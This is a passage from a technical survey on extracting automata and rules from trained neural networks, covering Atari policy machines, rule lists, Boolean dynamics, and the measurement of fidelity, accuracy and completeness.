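3. Train two autoencoders, one on the hidden states and one on the features. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1.
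4. Insert the autoencoders into the original network, so that hidden states and features pass through these codes at every step.
5. If the score drops, train the new network to give each action the same probability as the original network did.
6. Run the new network and record its transitions. Each distinct hidden-state code becomes a state of the machine, and each distinct feature code becomes an input symbol.
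7. Minimise the machine, and merge input symbols that always have the same effect.

The result is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has an output, here an action. The goal of step 5 is fidelity to the original network rather than a higher score.

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on the Tomita languages. With 16 code units, it found the smallest correct automaton for every language except language 6, where the automaton had 11 states instead of 3. The network trained on language 6 was itself only 99 per cent accurate. With 8 code units, the automaton for language 5 had 115 states instead of 4, and its accuracy fell to 96 per cent.

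They then extracted machines for six Atari games, using four combinations of code sizes for each. The ranges in the table cover all four:

| Game | Original score | Score with codes inserted | Score after step 5 | States before minimisation | States after | Input symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
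| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Minimisation did not change any of the scores. The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from the autoencoders, which reconstructed some rare situations badly. In Breakout, for example, the player must press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the network with codes never did so and waited until time ran out.

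The small machines also showed how some policies used memory. In the Pong machine, the input symbol alone determines the next state, so the machine is just a list of rules from images to actions. The Bowling and Freeway machines each have only one input symbol, so the image doesn't affect the action. The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy performs a fixed opening sequence and then repeats a loop, which is not obvious from watching it play.

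### What minimisation can hide

Two of the three researchers later found the minimised versions of these machines hard to interpret. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained new networks and looked at which images led into or out of each state. In the minimised machine for Ms. Pac-Man, a single state handled an image from early in the game, one with a ghost right next to the player, and one from near the end with few rewards left.

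Minimisation preserves the machine's recorded behaviour, but it pays no attention to what the states mean to a person. A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that a machine always plays "up", "up", "down", and that the recorded transitions are:

- state 1 (up), on image A, goes to state 2;
- state 2 (up), on image B, goes to state 3 (down).

State 1 never received image B, and state 2 never received image A, so the two can be merged without contradicting the record. The machine then stays in the merged state on image A and moves to "down" on image B. Its choice between "up" and "down" seems to depend on the image, although the original machine only went through its states in order.

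Similarly, one machine for Boxing had 1,097 states, none of which ever led to more than one next state. The minimised version had 14 states, and in all of them the next state depended on the image.

Danesh and colleagues therefore keep the full machine and simplify only the diagram. They replace each sequence without branches with a single arrow, merge parallel arrows, and unroll loops that the machine goes through only once. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the image. For each decision point, they compare images that lead to different branches and calculate how much each pixel contributes to the difference in the code.

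They then test whether the decision matters by removing one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sending the machine down the most frequent branch instead. If the score does not fall by more than a set amount, they leave the branch out.

In Pong, the simplified diagram had a single decision point, which the machine reached once per round before following one of three loops. The images behind two of these loops were almost identical, differing because the ball starts from a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds. When Danesh and colleagues removed all but one loop, the machine still achieved the maximum score of 21. They compare such a policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number.

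The same thing happened in all seven games. The table gives the results for the larger of their two code sizes:

| Game | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score before and after pruning | States in the minimised machine | Decision points in the minimised machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60, 60 | 4 | 3 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 100, 100 | 14 | 14 |
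| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 404, 404 | 11 | 11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060, 3,080 | 9 | 9 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21, 21 | 4 | 4 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 2,580, 2,580 | 17 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820, 1,820 | 11 | 11 |

A machine without decision points plays a fixed list of actions, regardless of what is on the screen. This works because the games in these experiments were deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same game. The results show that these policies did not need the images to achieve their scores. The original networks may still have used the images, since pruning can change which actions the machine takes. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list of actions exists for any deterministic game, but argue that a network need not learn one, and that it was reasonable to expect these networks to use the images in a meaningful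 way.

Determinism may also explain why the two studies describe Pong in opposite ways. Koul and colleagues concluded that the images alone determine the actions, whereas in the later study memory alone was enough. If a game always unfolds in the same way, each image appears at a known step, so "at this image, move right" and "at this step, move right" can describe the same play. Only a situation in which the two rules call for different actions, such as an image appearing at the wrong time, could show which one a network follows.

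The machines were more informative for control tasks with random starting positions. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, pruning left four states and two decision points, and the score stayed at 500. The machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right, which is a sensible way to slow the pole.

In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, pruning removed only 19 of 249 decision points in one machine, so the observations clearly mattered. Minimising that machine to 19 states lowered its score from 205 to 147, probably because random landings produced combinations of state and observation missing from the record. When Danesh and colleagues tried randomised Atari games, different episodes shared few states. They suggest that either the codes were unsuitable or the networks had learned many separate action sequences and followed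 whichever fitted best.

Recent work also aims to prove properties of the extracted machines. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a probabilistic machine to the observations and actions recorded from a recurrent policy, in tasks where the agent sees only part of its situation. A verification program can then check the machine. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracts machines from trained recurrent controllers by grouping nearby hidden states, or by pushing the network towards deterministic transitions. Its proofs concern the extracted machines and apply to the networks only under additional conditions.

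### Rule lists from policies

For policies without memory, the rules can have the same form as Sun's. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) extracts such rules from a trained network using what the network has learned about the actions it did not choose. If two actions are almost equally good, a rule may specify either one.

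They illustrate this with a grid of 20 by 20 cells, in which an agent has to reach the top right corner. Apart from a muddy area near the middle, moving up and moving right are equally good in most cells. Ignoring the mud, "right" is a best action in all 380 cells outside the last column, so two rules are enough:

- if the agent is not in the last column, move right;
- if it is in the last column, move up.

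A standard rule-learning algorithm needs a single correct action for each cell. If it picks one of the best actions at random, "right" labels only about 200 of the 380 cells. The first rule then seems wrong almost half the time, and the algorithm produces a longer list of rules to fit the random choices.

Coppens and colleagues applied their method to a network that played a level of a Mario game. They recorded 50 episodes and treated an action as being as good as the most probable one if its probability was at least 90 per cent as high. For example, if the network gives "jump" the highest probability, 0.40, and "right" 0.37, both count as equally good, because the cut-off is 0.36. The method returned ten rules, one of which is that Mario should move right if a red coin is in front of him and a brick is in a particular position.

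Seven of the ten rules specify jumping. This is most often the best action, so the rules fit the recorded choices well, but an agent that follows them cannot finish the level because it rarely moves right. The second stage of the method corrects this:

1. Let the network play, and find the rule that applies at each step.
2. If the rule and the network choose different actions, add the situation and the network's action to that rule's training examples.
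3. Add a similar number of examples that the rule classified correctly.
4. Learn more specific rules from these examples, starting from the original rule.

In the grid, this stage replaced the first rule with six that lead the agent around the mud. In the Mario game, the refined rules scored about as well as the network over 50 episodes.

This tuning should increase fidelity, because each correction comes from the network. But Coppens and colleagues report only the scores, not how often the refined rules and the network agree. When several actions are equally good, the rules can match the network's score while often choosing different actions. The comparison also covers only situations that the network reaches, so it misses errors in situations that only the rules would lead to.

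Other methods tune the rules for reward alone, which can make them match the network's decisions less closely. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) first learns an ordered list of rules from a network's decisions and writes it as a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. A second stage adds, removes or reorders rules, and keeps a change only if it increases the expected reward.

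Garrido-Merchán also derives how much reward is lost by replacing the network with the rules:

*J*(network) − *J*(rules) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ *d*(*s*) · *A*(*s*)

*J* is the expected total reward, and γ is the discount factor from Q-learning. The sum covers only the situations *s* where the rules' action differs from the network's preferred action. The weight *d*(*s*) is the share of time the network spends in *s*, with later steps counting for less. *A*(*s*) is how much more reward the agent would earn by taking the network's action in *s* rather than the rules' action, if it followed the rules from then on.

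Rules with the same fidelity to a network can perform very differently. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and the rules agree with the network 99 per cent of the time. If the network's action is better by 0.02 wherever they differ, the rules' return is lower than the network's by 100 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02. If the network's action is better by 0.5, the rules' return is lower by 0.5. If it is worse by 0.02, the rules' return is higher by 0.02.

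Garrido-Merchán tested the method on a task with 16,944 possible situations, in which an agent must fetch a key and open a door. The edited programs earned the highest possible reward in every run. When the networks had only limited training, the programs did better than the networks in all 15 runs.

In a similar task, a nine-rule program learned on an 8-by-8 grid also worked on 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids, while decision trees based on exact positions received no reward on the new sizes. But the program uses a built-in function that finds the shortest path to the key, the door or the goal. Its success on new grids depends on this function, so that success is not evidence that the network computes shortest paths.

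Agents that perform equally well can also act differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) replaced a pendulum-balancing network with a small decision tree. The tree performed as well as the network, but it switched the force rapidly on and off, whereas the network adjusted the force smoothly. In a real machine, such switching could cause wear that the score does not measure.

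### Rules for the next state of a system

A network can also learn to predict how a system will change without acting in it. Inoue, Ribeiro and Sakama (2013), in *Learning from interpretation transition*, study systems whose variables are either true or false, such as genes that are switched on or off. An "interpretation" is a complete list of these values at one moment. Their algorithm, LFIT, takes pairs of successive interpretations and infers rules that produce the second from the first.

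This original method uses no network. Gentet, Tourret and Inoue, in *Learning from Interpretation Transition using Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, add one because real records are usually incomplete, and a network may be able to predict the missing transitions. Tourret, Gentet and Inoue, in *Learning Human-Understandable Description of Dynamical Systems from Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, give an example with three variables, *p*, *q* and *r*:

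| Now: *p*, *q*, *r* | Next: *p*, *q*, *r* |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The method trains a feedforward network with one hidden layer, adding hidden units until its predictions stop improving. It then removes as many links as it can without increasing the error on the training data. For each output, it runs the network on every combination of the inputs still connected to that output and records which combinations turn that output on.

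The output for *q* turns on for 1, 0, 0, for 1, 1, 0 and for 1, 1, 1. In the first two combinations, only *q* differs, so they reduce to "*p* and not *r*". In the last two, only *r* differs, so they reduce to "*p* and *q*". The complete set of rules is:

- *p* will be true if *q* is true now;
- *q* will be true if *p* is true and *r* is false now, or if *p* and *q* are both true now;
- *r* will be true if *p* is true now.

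These rules refer to the states of the outside system, not to the network's hidden units. Because the method tries every combination, the rules reproduce the pruned network's outputs exactly, but they are correct about the system only if the network is. For example, if the network wrongly predicted that *q* would be true after 1, 0, 1, the rule for *q* would shrink to "*q* will be true if *p* is true now". This simpler rule would still match the network but would be wrong about the system.

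Gentet and colleagues tested the method on models of the genes that control cell division in mammals and in two kinds of yeast. They trained each network on 15 per cent of the possible transitions and tested it on the rest. On average, the pruned networks predicted 1.4 per cent of values wrongly for the mammalian model, 1.2 per cent for fission yeast and 0.2 per cent for budding yeast. LFIT without a network had error rates of 36 per cent for the mammalian model and 33 per cent for fission yeast. With ten variables, an average error of 1.4 per cent per value could still make as many as 14 per cent of complete predictions wrong. Some extracted rules were wrong and some correct rules were missing, though pruning reduced both problems.

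Trying every combination of inputs becomes impractical when an output depends on many of them, so recent methods use networks whose weights can be read as rules. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes networks in which each unit represents an AND or an OR. For an AND unit, a positive weight means that an input probably has to be true, a negative weight that it probably has to be false, and a zero weight that it does not matter. Perreault and colleagues report that their networks recover the rules of Boolean systems better than earlier methods.

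*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) also extracts rules from networks trained on gene models. One rule is that gene 4 will be on if gene 6 is on and gene 9 is off. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) describes NeurRL, a 2025 network whose weights give first-order rules. These rules can contain variables that stand for any object, so one rule can replace many that each name a particular object.

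## How are the fidelity and completeness of extracted rules measured?

Many of the results so far are scores on a task. They show how well the rules work, but not how closely the rules match the network. Fidelity measures that match, while accuracy compares the rules with the correct answers. For a random input *x* from a stated distribution,

fidelity = Pr[*R*(*x*) = *N*(*x*)]

accuracy = Pr[*R*(*x*) = *h*(*x*)]

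where Pr stands for probability, *R*(*x*) is the rules' answer, *N*(*x*) is the network's answer and *h*(*x*) is the correct one. Zhou gives equivalent formulas for a fixed test set. If every answer is "accept" or "reject", fidelity is the number of inputs that both accept plus the number that both reject, divided by the total number of inputs.

### Fidelity depends on the inputs

Extracted rules can agree with a network on almost all of one set of inputs and almost none of another. Tomita language 1 consists of strings of 1s, so it contains only one of the 16,384 binary strings of length 14. A machine that rejects everything therefore agrees with a perfect network on 99.99 per cent of these strings. Measuring fidelity separately on the strings that the network accepts and those it rejects reveals the fault, because fidelity is zero on the accepted strings and 100 per cent on the rejected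 ones.

Measured fidelity also depends on the length of the strings. The two-state machine for the slowly drifting one-unit network has a fidelity of 100 per cent on strings of up to 34 symbols, but close to 50 per cent on very long random strings.

Wang and colleagues found an even larger gap in a second-order network trained on Tomita language 4 (no three 0s in a row), using strings of 3 to 15 symbols. After 40 passes through the training data, the network classified every short test string correctly, but only 0.97 per cent of 100,000 random strings of 200 symbols. The machine they extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly, so it agreed with the network on only about 1 per cent of them, even though the two agreed on the short strings.

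Only about 6 in 100 million random strings of this length lack three 0s in a row, so nearly every string in the long test should be rejected. The network accepted almost all of them. A machine that rejected everything would also have scored 100 per cent, so the long test alone could not show that the extracted machine was correct.

### Networks that return probabilities

Jacobsson points out that fidelity has no clear definition for probabilistic machines, and that different measures may give conflicting results. Suppose that the network and the machine have read the same string, and that each gives a probability for every possible next symbol. Let *P*(*a*) be the network's probability for symbol *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the machine's. Three common measures are:

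- top-choice agreement, which is how often the same symbol has the highest probability in both;
- total variation distance, ½ Σ |*P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)|, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all;
- Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P*(*a*) log₂(*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)), which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and has no upper limit.

The measures can rank two machines differently:

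| Network: *a*, *b* | Machine: *a*, *b* | Same top choice | Total variation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 | no | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.51, 0.49 | yes | 0.48 | 0.89 |

The machine in the second row has higher top-choice agreement, although its probabilities are much further from the network's. This gap may not matter to a user who only wants the most likely next symbol, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to know how certain the network is.

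The divergence is infinite if the machine gives zero probability to a symbol that the network might produce. This can easily happen when a researcher builds the machine from a sample, because the sample may not include every possible transition. Divergences also add up along a string. An average of 0.029 per symbol becomes 2.9 over 100 symbols, so a string of that length generated by the network is typically about seven times as probable under the network as under the machine.

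For a weighted automaton whose outputs are not probabilities, a simple measure is the average squared difference between its outputs and the network's. Like fidelity, all these averages depend on which strings are chosen.

### Fidelity when the network makes mistakes

On a yes-or-no task, the rules and the network disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong. If both are wrong, they give the same answer. Let *e*(*N*) be the network's error rate, *e*(*R*) the rules' error rate, and *w* the share of inputs on which both are wrong. Then

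fidelity = 1 − *e*(*N*) − *e*(*R*) + 2*w*.

Suppose that the network is 90 per cent accurate and the rules are 95 per cent accurate. On 100 inputs, the network makes ten errors and the rules make five. Fidelity depends on how many of these errors they share:

| Both wrong | Only the network wrong | Only the rules wrong | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 85% |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 87% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 91% |
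| 5 | 5 | 0 | 95% |

Fidelity can therefore be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent. Perfectly accurate rules would disagree with the network only on its ten errors, so their fidelity would be 90 per cent. For fidelity to reach 100 per cent, the rules' accuracy would have to fall to 90 per cent.

The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who knows both accuracies and the fidelity can calculate how many of the network's errors the rules reproduce. With a fidelity of 87 per cent, the rules in the example reproduce only one error in ten. They would be of little use for finding the network's faults, although 87 per cent may sound high. (If there are more than two possible answers, the rules and the network can both be wrong in different ways, so fidelity may be lower than the formula gives.)

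When the network and the rules are both almost perfectly accurate, fidelity must also be high. If each is 99.9 per cent accurate, fidelity is at least 99.8 per cent, even if the rules reproduce none of the network's errors. This may be why early researchers gave so little attention to the difference between fidelity and accuracy. Jacobsson found no study of recurrent networks that tested fidelity separately from accuracy, and noted that most studies used networks that had learned their tasks well.

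The difference between fidelity and accuracy is much clearer when the network has learned badly. Mayr's LSTM was wrong on 43 per cent of test strings. The automata extracted from it disagreed with it on less than 5 per cent, so their accuracy must have been between 52 and 62 per cent.

### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou argued in 2004 that high fidelity and high accuracy can be incompatible, and called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the network gets a test input wrong, rules that match its output lose accuracy, while rules that give the correct answer lose fidelity.

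Zhou and his colleagues had encountered the problem with an extraction algorithm they developed. Depending on its settings, it could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or with moderate fidelity and high accuracy, and they had no basis for choosing between the two.

In an extreme example, the network for Tomita language 4 classified 0.33 per cent of the long strings correctly after 10 passes through the training data, and the machine extracted from it classified 0.14 per cent correctly. Since both were wrong on almost every string, they agreed on at least 99.5 per cent of them. After 40 passes, the extracted machine was perfect on the long strings, but its fidelity to the network was about 1 per cent.

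Zhou's solution is to choose quality measures according to the purpose of the rules. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the goal is a system that is accurate and easy to understand, and the network is only a tool for producing it. He considers this the main goal of the field, because a network is worth using only where it is more accurate than other learning methods. Copying the network's errors does not serve this goal, so he would drop fidelity as a quality measure. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the goal is to understand how a trained network works. Here he would drop accuracy instead, since rules that are more accurate than the network cannot show how it works. He keeps consistency and comprehensibility for both goals.

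An extracted machine that generalises better than its network, as happened in several early studies, cannot have perfect fidelity. If the machine is 5 percentage points more accurate than the network on a set of strings, the two disagree on at least 5 per cent of that set.

Accuracy is still useful for understanding the network, because fidelity alone measures only how often the rules and the network disagree. It does not show whether the rules failed to reproduce the network's errors or added new ones.

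The choice of test strings can also make rules look better than they are. Wang and colleagues trained two networks with nine hidden units on languages 3 and 4. On short test strings, the networks made no errors and the extracted machines were 93 and 98 per cent accurate, so these figures are also the machines' fidelity. On strings of up to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors as the strings got longer, while the machines made fewer and became more accurate than the networks.

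Wang and colleagues suggest that extracted machines could therefore help with long sequences. But they point out that a larger share of strings falls outside the language as length increases, and that the faulty machines correctly rejected many of these. The machines had not become better at recognising strings that belong to the language.

### Three meanings of completeness

For a finite automaton, completeness usually means that every state has a transition for every symbol. Breadth-first search guarantees this, but sampling can miss some transitions. Researchers can complete the automaton by adding a rejecting state and sending all the missing transitions there. It then accepts or rejects every string, but the added transitions were not extracted from the network.

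Completeness can also mean coverage. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define it as the share of input examples to which at least one rule applies. By this definition, Thrun's 10,000 rules for the robot arm were 84.4 per cent complete. Coverage does not measure whether the rules agree with the network. If rules apply to 80 per cent of inputs and match the network on 99 per cent of those, they match it on only 79.2 per cent of all inputs. A default rule such as "otherwise, reject" raises coverage to 100 per cent, so coverage figures are only informative if the researcher also states whether the rules include one.

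In logic, a set of rules is complete if everything the network does follows from the rules, and sound if everything that follows from the rules is true of the network. For example, a network might have three inputs, A, B and C, and an output that is on when at least two of the inputs are on. Each rule gives a condition for the output to be on, and if no rule applies, the output is assumed to be off. The rules are sound if the output is on whenever a rule applies, and complete if a rule applies whenever the output is on.

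| Conditions for the output to be on | Sound | Complete | Agreement on the eight possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | no | 6 of 8 |
| A; or B and C | no | yes | 7 of 8 |
| A and B; or A and C; or B and C | yes | yes | 8 of 8 |

The rules in the second row are unsound because the output is off when only A is on, yet they have higher fidelity than the sound rule in the first row. Someone who needs every "on" prediction to be correct should still prefer the first row. Fidelity does not reflect this preference because it counts every disagreement equally.

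### The cost of guarantees

Guaranteeing that extracted rules hold for every input requires a proof about the network, because testing a sample leaves other inputs unchecked. Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) developed an extraction method and proved it sound in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*. The method arranges the possible inputs in a partial order, which reduces the number it has to test. In the three-input network, for example, turning on another input can never turn the output off, so once a search has found that A and B are enough to turn it on, it does not need to test A, B and C together.

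The method is sound and complete for a class of networks that Garcez and colleagues call "regular" (a term unrelated to regular languages). Other networks always contain regular parts, so the method extracts rules from each part and combines them in a way that preserves soundness. The extracted rules also had very high fidelity in tests on real problems.

Complete extraction can take an impractical amount of computation. In 1996 Golea proved that extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases. Zhou reports that the same is true of extracting rules directly from the data, so skipping the network does not avoid the difficulty. These are worst-case results, and Jacobsson notes that it is unclear how much time the shortcuts in existing methods save in practice.

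In slides for a conference on machine learning in finance, d'Avila Garcez (2020) describes a choice between sound and complete extraction, which may be intractable, and efficient extraction, which may be unsound and work more like a learning algorithm that generalises from examples. He considers soundness and completeness necessary if the network makes decisions in a safety-critical setting.

Even checking finished rules can be hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies rules of the form "if the input meets condition φ, the output meets condition ψ" for feedforward networks of ReLU units, which output their incoming total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Wurm proves that deciding whether such a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete, so a false rule always has a counterexample that is quick to check, but no known method can quickly confirm every true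 rule.

The proof uses Boolean satisfiability, the hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. For any such formula, Wurm constructs a network whose output reaches 1 for some input between 0 and 1 if the formula can be true, and otherwise stays below 1. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula can never be true. A fast method for checking every rule would therefore also be a fast method for solving satisfiability.

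A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active. A computer can therefore quickly check whether a counterexample exists for a given set of active units by solving a system of linear conditions, but the number of possible sets doubles with each additional unit.

Wurm also studies whether a set of rules is "exhaustive", meaning that it allows at most one output for each input. Exhaustiveness is close to logical completeness and at least as hard to check. A finite, consistent set of rules of the usual forms can be exhaustive only if the network gives the same output for every input.

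A finite set of rules about ranges of values cannot fully describe a network that returns its input. One rule might be "if the input is between 0.5 and 0.6, the output is between 0.5 and 0.6". Another network could rearrange the outputs within this range and still obey the rule. Narrower ranges leave less freedom, but some always remains because the conditions of a rule can refer to the input or the output but cannot state that the two are equal.

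This limit concerns exact numerical outputs. If a ReLU network only has to accept or reject inputs, a finite set of rules can describe its decisions exactly, because flat boundaries divide its input space into finitely many regions. However, the number of regions may be enormous.

Wurm chose the word "exhaustive" because earlier papers often use "fidelity" and "completeness" to mean agreement with the training data rather than with the network. Readers therefore have to check which kind of agreement each reported figure measures.

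### Comparing networks on the Tomita languages

*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested extraction from five types of network on all seven Tomita languages. The types were second-order networks, LSTMs, GRUs, Elman's simple recurrent networks and multiplicative integration networks (MI-RNNs). Elman's networks add the contributions of the input and the hidden state, and MI-RNNs also multiply them unit by unit. For each language, all the networks had about the same number of weights and learned to classify every training string correctly.

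For each type and language, Wang and colleagues trained ten networks with different starting values for the hidden state. As in their study of second-order networks, they extracted machines by k-means with every *k* from 3 to 15, which gave 130 machines for each combination. They reported two measures:

- the average accuracy of the machines on test strings;
- the success rate, which is the share of machines that classified every test string correctly.

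Both measures compare the machine with the true language, and neither compares it with the network.

To explain differences between the languages, Wang and colleagues define the entropy of a language as

*H* = 1 + lim log₂(*r*(1 − *r*)) / *N*,

where *r* is the share of strings of length *N* that belong to the language, and the limit is for ever longer strings. Language 1 has one string of each length, so *r* is 1/2^*N* and *H* is 0. In language 5, half of all strings of even length belong, so the logarithm stays at −2 while *N* grows, and *H* is 1.

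A second measure, the average edit distance, is based on the number of symbols that must change to move a string into or out of the language. Wang and colleagues average this number separately for strings inside and outside the language, then take the mean of the two averages. In language 1, changing any symbol of an accepted string makes it incorrect, so the distance is 1. A rejected string of 14 symbols contains seven 0s on average, all of which must become 1s. The average edit distance is therefore (1 + 7)/2 = 4.

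| Languages | Strings in the language as length grows | Entropy | Average edit distance at length 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7 | number grows slowly (polynomially) | 0 | 4.00, 4.00, 1.75 |
| 3, 4 | number grows exponentially, but the share shrinks | between 0 and 1 | 1.30, 1.22 |
| 5, 6 | share stays roughly the same | 1 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Languages 5 and 6 are the most complex by both measures. Changing a single symbol can always change whether a string belongs to the language, so a network has to take account of every symbol.

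For Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs, the average accuracy of the extracted machines fell as the entropy of the language rose. Second-order networks and MI-RNNs did not follow this trend, and only they yielded any correct machines for languages 5 and 6. Success rates were often low even for simpler languages. Machines from Elman networks were close to 100 per cent accurate on language 2, but only about 10 per cent of them were completely correct.

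The LSTMs and GRUs had learned the training strings perfectly, and faster than the other types, so the decline does not show that they failed to learn the harder languages. If a network also makes no errors on the test strings, the accuracy of its extracted machine equals the machine's fidelity, and a low figure means that the extraction failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gates in LSTMs and GRUs can distinguish states that are too close together for k-means to separate. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's results support this explanation, since their query method extracted the correct automaton from a GRU network for every Tomita language.

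The range of *k* also lowered the success rates. In their earlier experiments with second-order networks, Wang and colleagues extracted machines with six, five and seven states for languages 3, 4 and 7, whose correct automata have five, four and five. The extra states affected only strings shorter than three symbols, which were not in the training data. A machine with seven states needs at least seven clusters, so four of the 13 values of *k* were bound to fail for language 7.

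These larger machines still counted as correct because the test set also lacked such short strings. The extra states are errors relative to the true language, but they could accurately describe the networks, which had never learned how to handle very short strings.

### Measured fidelity after noisy training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, add a measure that does compare the machine with the network. If both are perfect on the test set, their fidelity is automatically 100 per cent. To make the comparison more realistic, they reversed the labels of two positive and two negative training strings, trained the networks again and extracted machines with *k* = 20. The fidelities were:

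| Network | Language 3 | Language 4 | Language 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Elman | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| MI-RNN | 98% | 69% | 40% |
| GRU | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| LSTM | 100% | 89% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that MI-RNNs are more sensitive to noise in the training data. However, the MI-RNN for language 7 was still 99 per cent accurate. The machine extracted from it agreed with it on 40 per cent of strings, so by the formula for yes-or-no tasks, the machine's accuracy must have been about 39 to 41 per cent. The extraction therefore failed even though the network tolerated the noise well. A larger *k* improved both the accuracy and the fidelity of the MI-RNN machines, which also suggests that the clusters caused the failure.

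The figures come from a single trial, and they leave out languages 5 and 6, where extraction from Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs had been least successful. They are also hard to compare with the fidelities reported by Merrill and Tsilivis and by Weiss and colleagues, because those come from different networks and test strings.

Fidelity on random strings is an average, so it can hide errors that a targeted search would find. Wang and colleagues ran such a search on the networks, checking them against the correct automata. They took random 200-symbol strings that a network classified correctly and looked for variants that differed by one symbol and had the same correct label, but that the network misclassified. For the Elman network on language 3, 96 per cent of the accepted strings had such a variant. The second-order networks and MI-RNNs made no such errors on any of the three languages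 tested.

A network can do badly on this test even if it is rarely wrong. If each string has 100 variants that remain in the language, and the network independently rejects each variant with a probability of 3 per cent, about 95 per cent of strings will have at least one wrongly rejected variant. Wang and colleagues point out that the extracted machine can replace the correct automaton in this search, to look for disagreements between the machine and the network.

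## Can a network with continuous states be described by a finite machine?

Whether a finite machine could match the network on every string depends on when two hidden states count as the same. Perfect fidelity on a set of test strings is not enough to show that one could.

In automata theory, two states are equivalent if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. A finite machine can therefore describe a network exactly if the hidden states the network can reach fall into finitely many groups of equivalent states. This is possible even with continuous activations. The one-unit network from the earlier sections can reach infinitely many values of *h*, but these form only 35 groups, so a machine with 35 states describes it exactly.

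### Small differences that grow

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that extraction methods ignore this definition because they group hidden states by how close together they are instead of by the behaviour that follows from them.

His example is a network with three hidden units and no input, which keeps updating its own hidden state. It outputs A when the first unit's activation is below zero, and B otherwise. Kolen followed 1,000 starting points, all within a ball of radius 0.01:

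- After one step, the points had moved together to another part of the space, and the ball had become longer in one direction.
- At the seventh step, they lay on both sides of the output boundary for the first time, so some gave A and others B.
- After 17 steps, they were spreading out along a two-dimensional sheet.
- After 50 steps, they covered the whole attractor, which is the set of points that the network settles into.

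The largest distance between the points grew exponentially until they filled the attractor. This sensitivity to initial conditions is a defining feature of chaos.

Another of Kolen's examples doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. It outputs A for numbers below 1/3, B from 1/3 to 2/3, and C above that. From region A, 0.1 moves to 0.2, which is still in A, but 0.3 moves to 0.6, which is in B. Using smaller regions only delays such splits, because even a region one millionth wide spreads over the whole range within 20 steps.

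A machine built from such regions needs transitions with several possible next states. Kolen adds that distinguishing a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many is very difficult and probably intractable.

The argument proves that no finite deterministic machine can reproduce a chaotic network from every starting point. It does not show that trained networks are chaotic, and Kolen presents his three-unit network as an equation, not as the result of training. Also, a network that classifies strings starts from one fixed hidden state. Strings up to a given length can take it to only finitely many points, so a finite machine for those strings always exists, and the difficulty is extending it to longer strings.

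### Clusters in untrained networks

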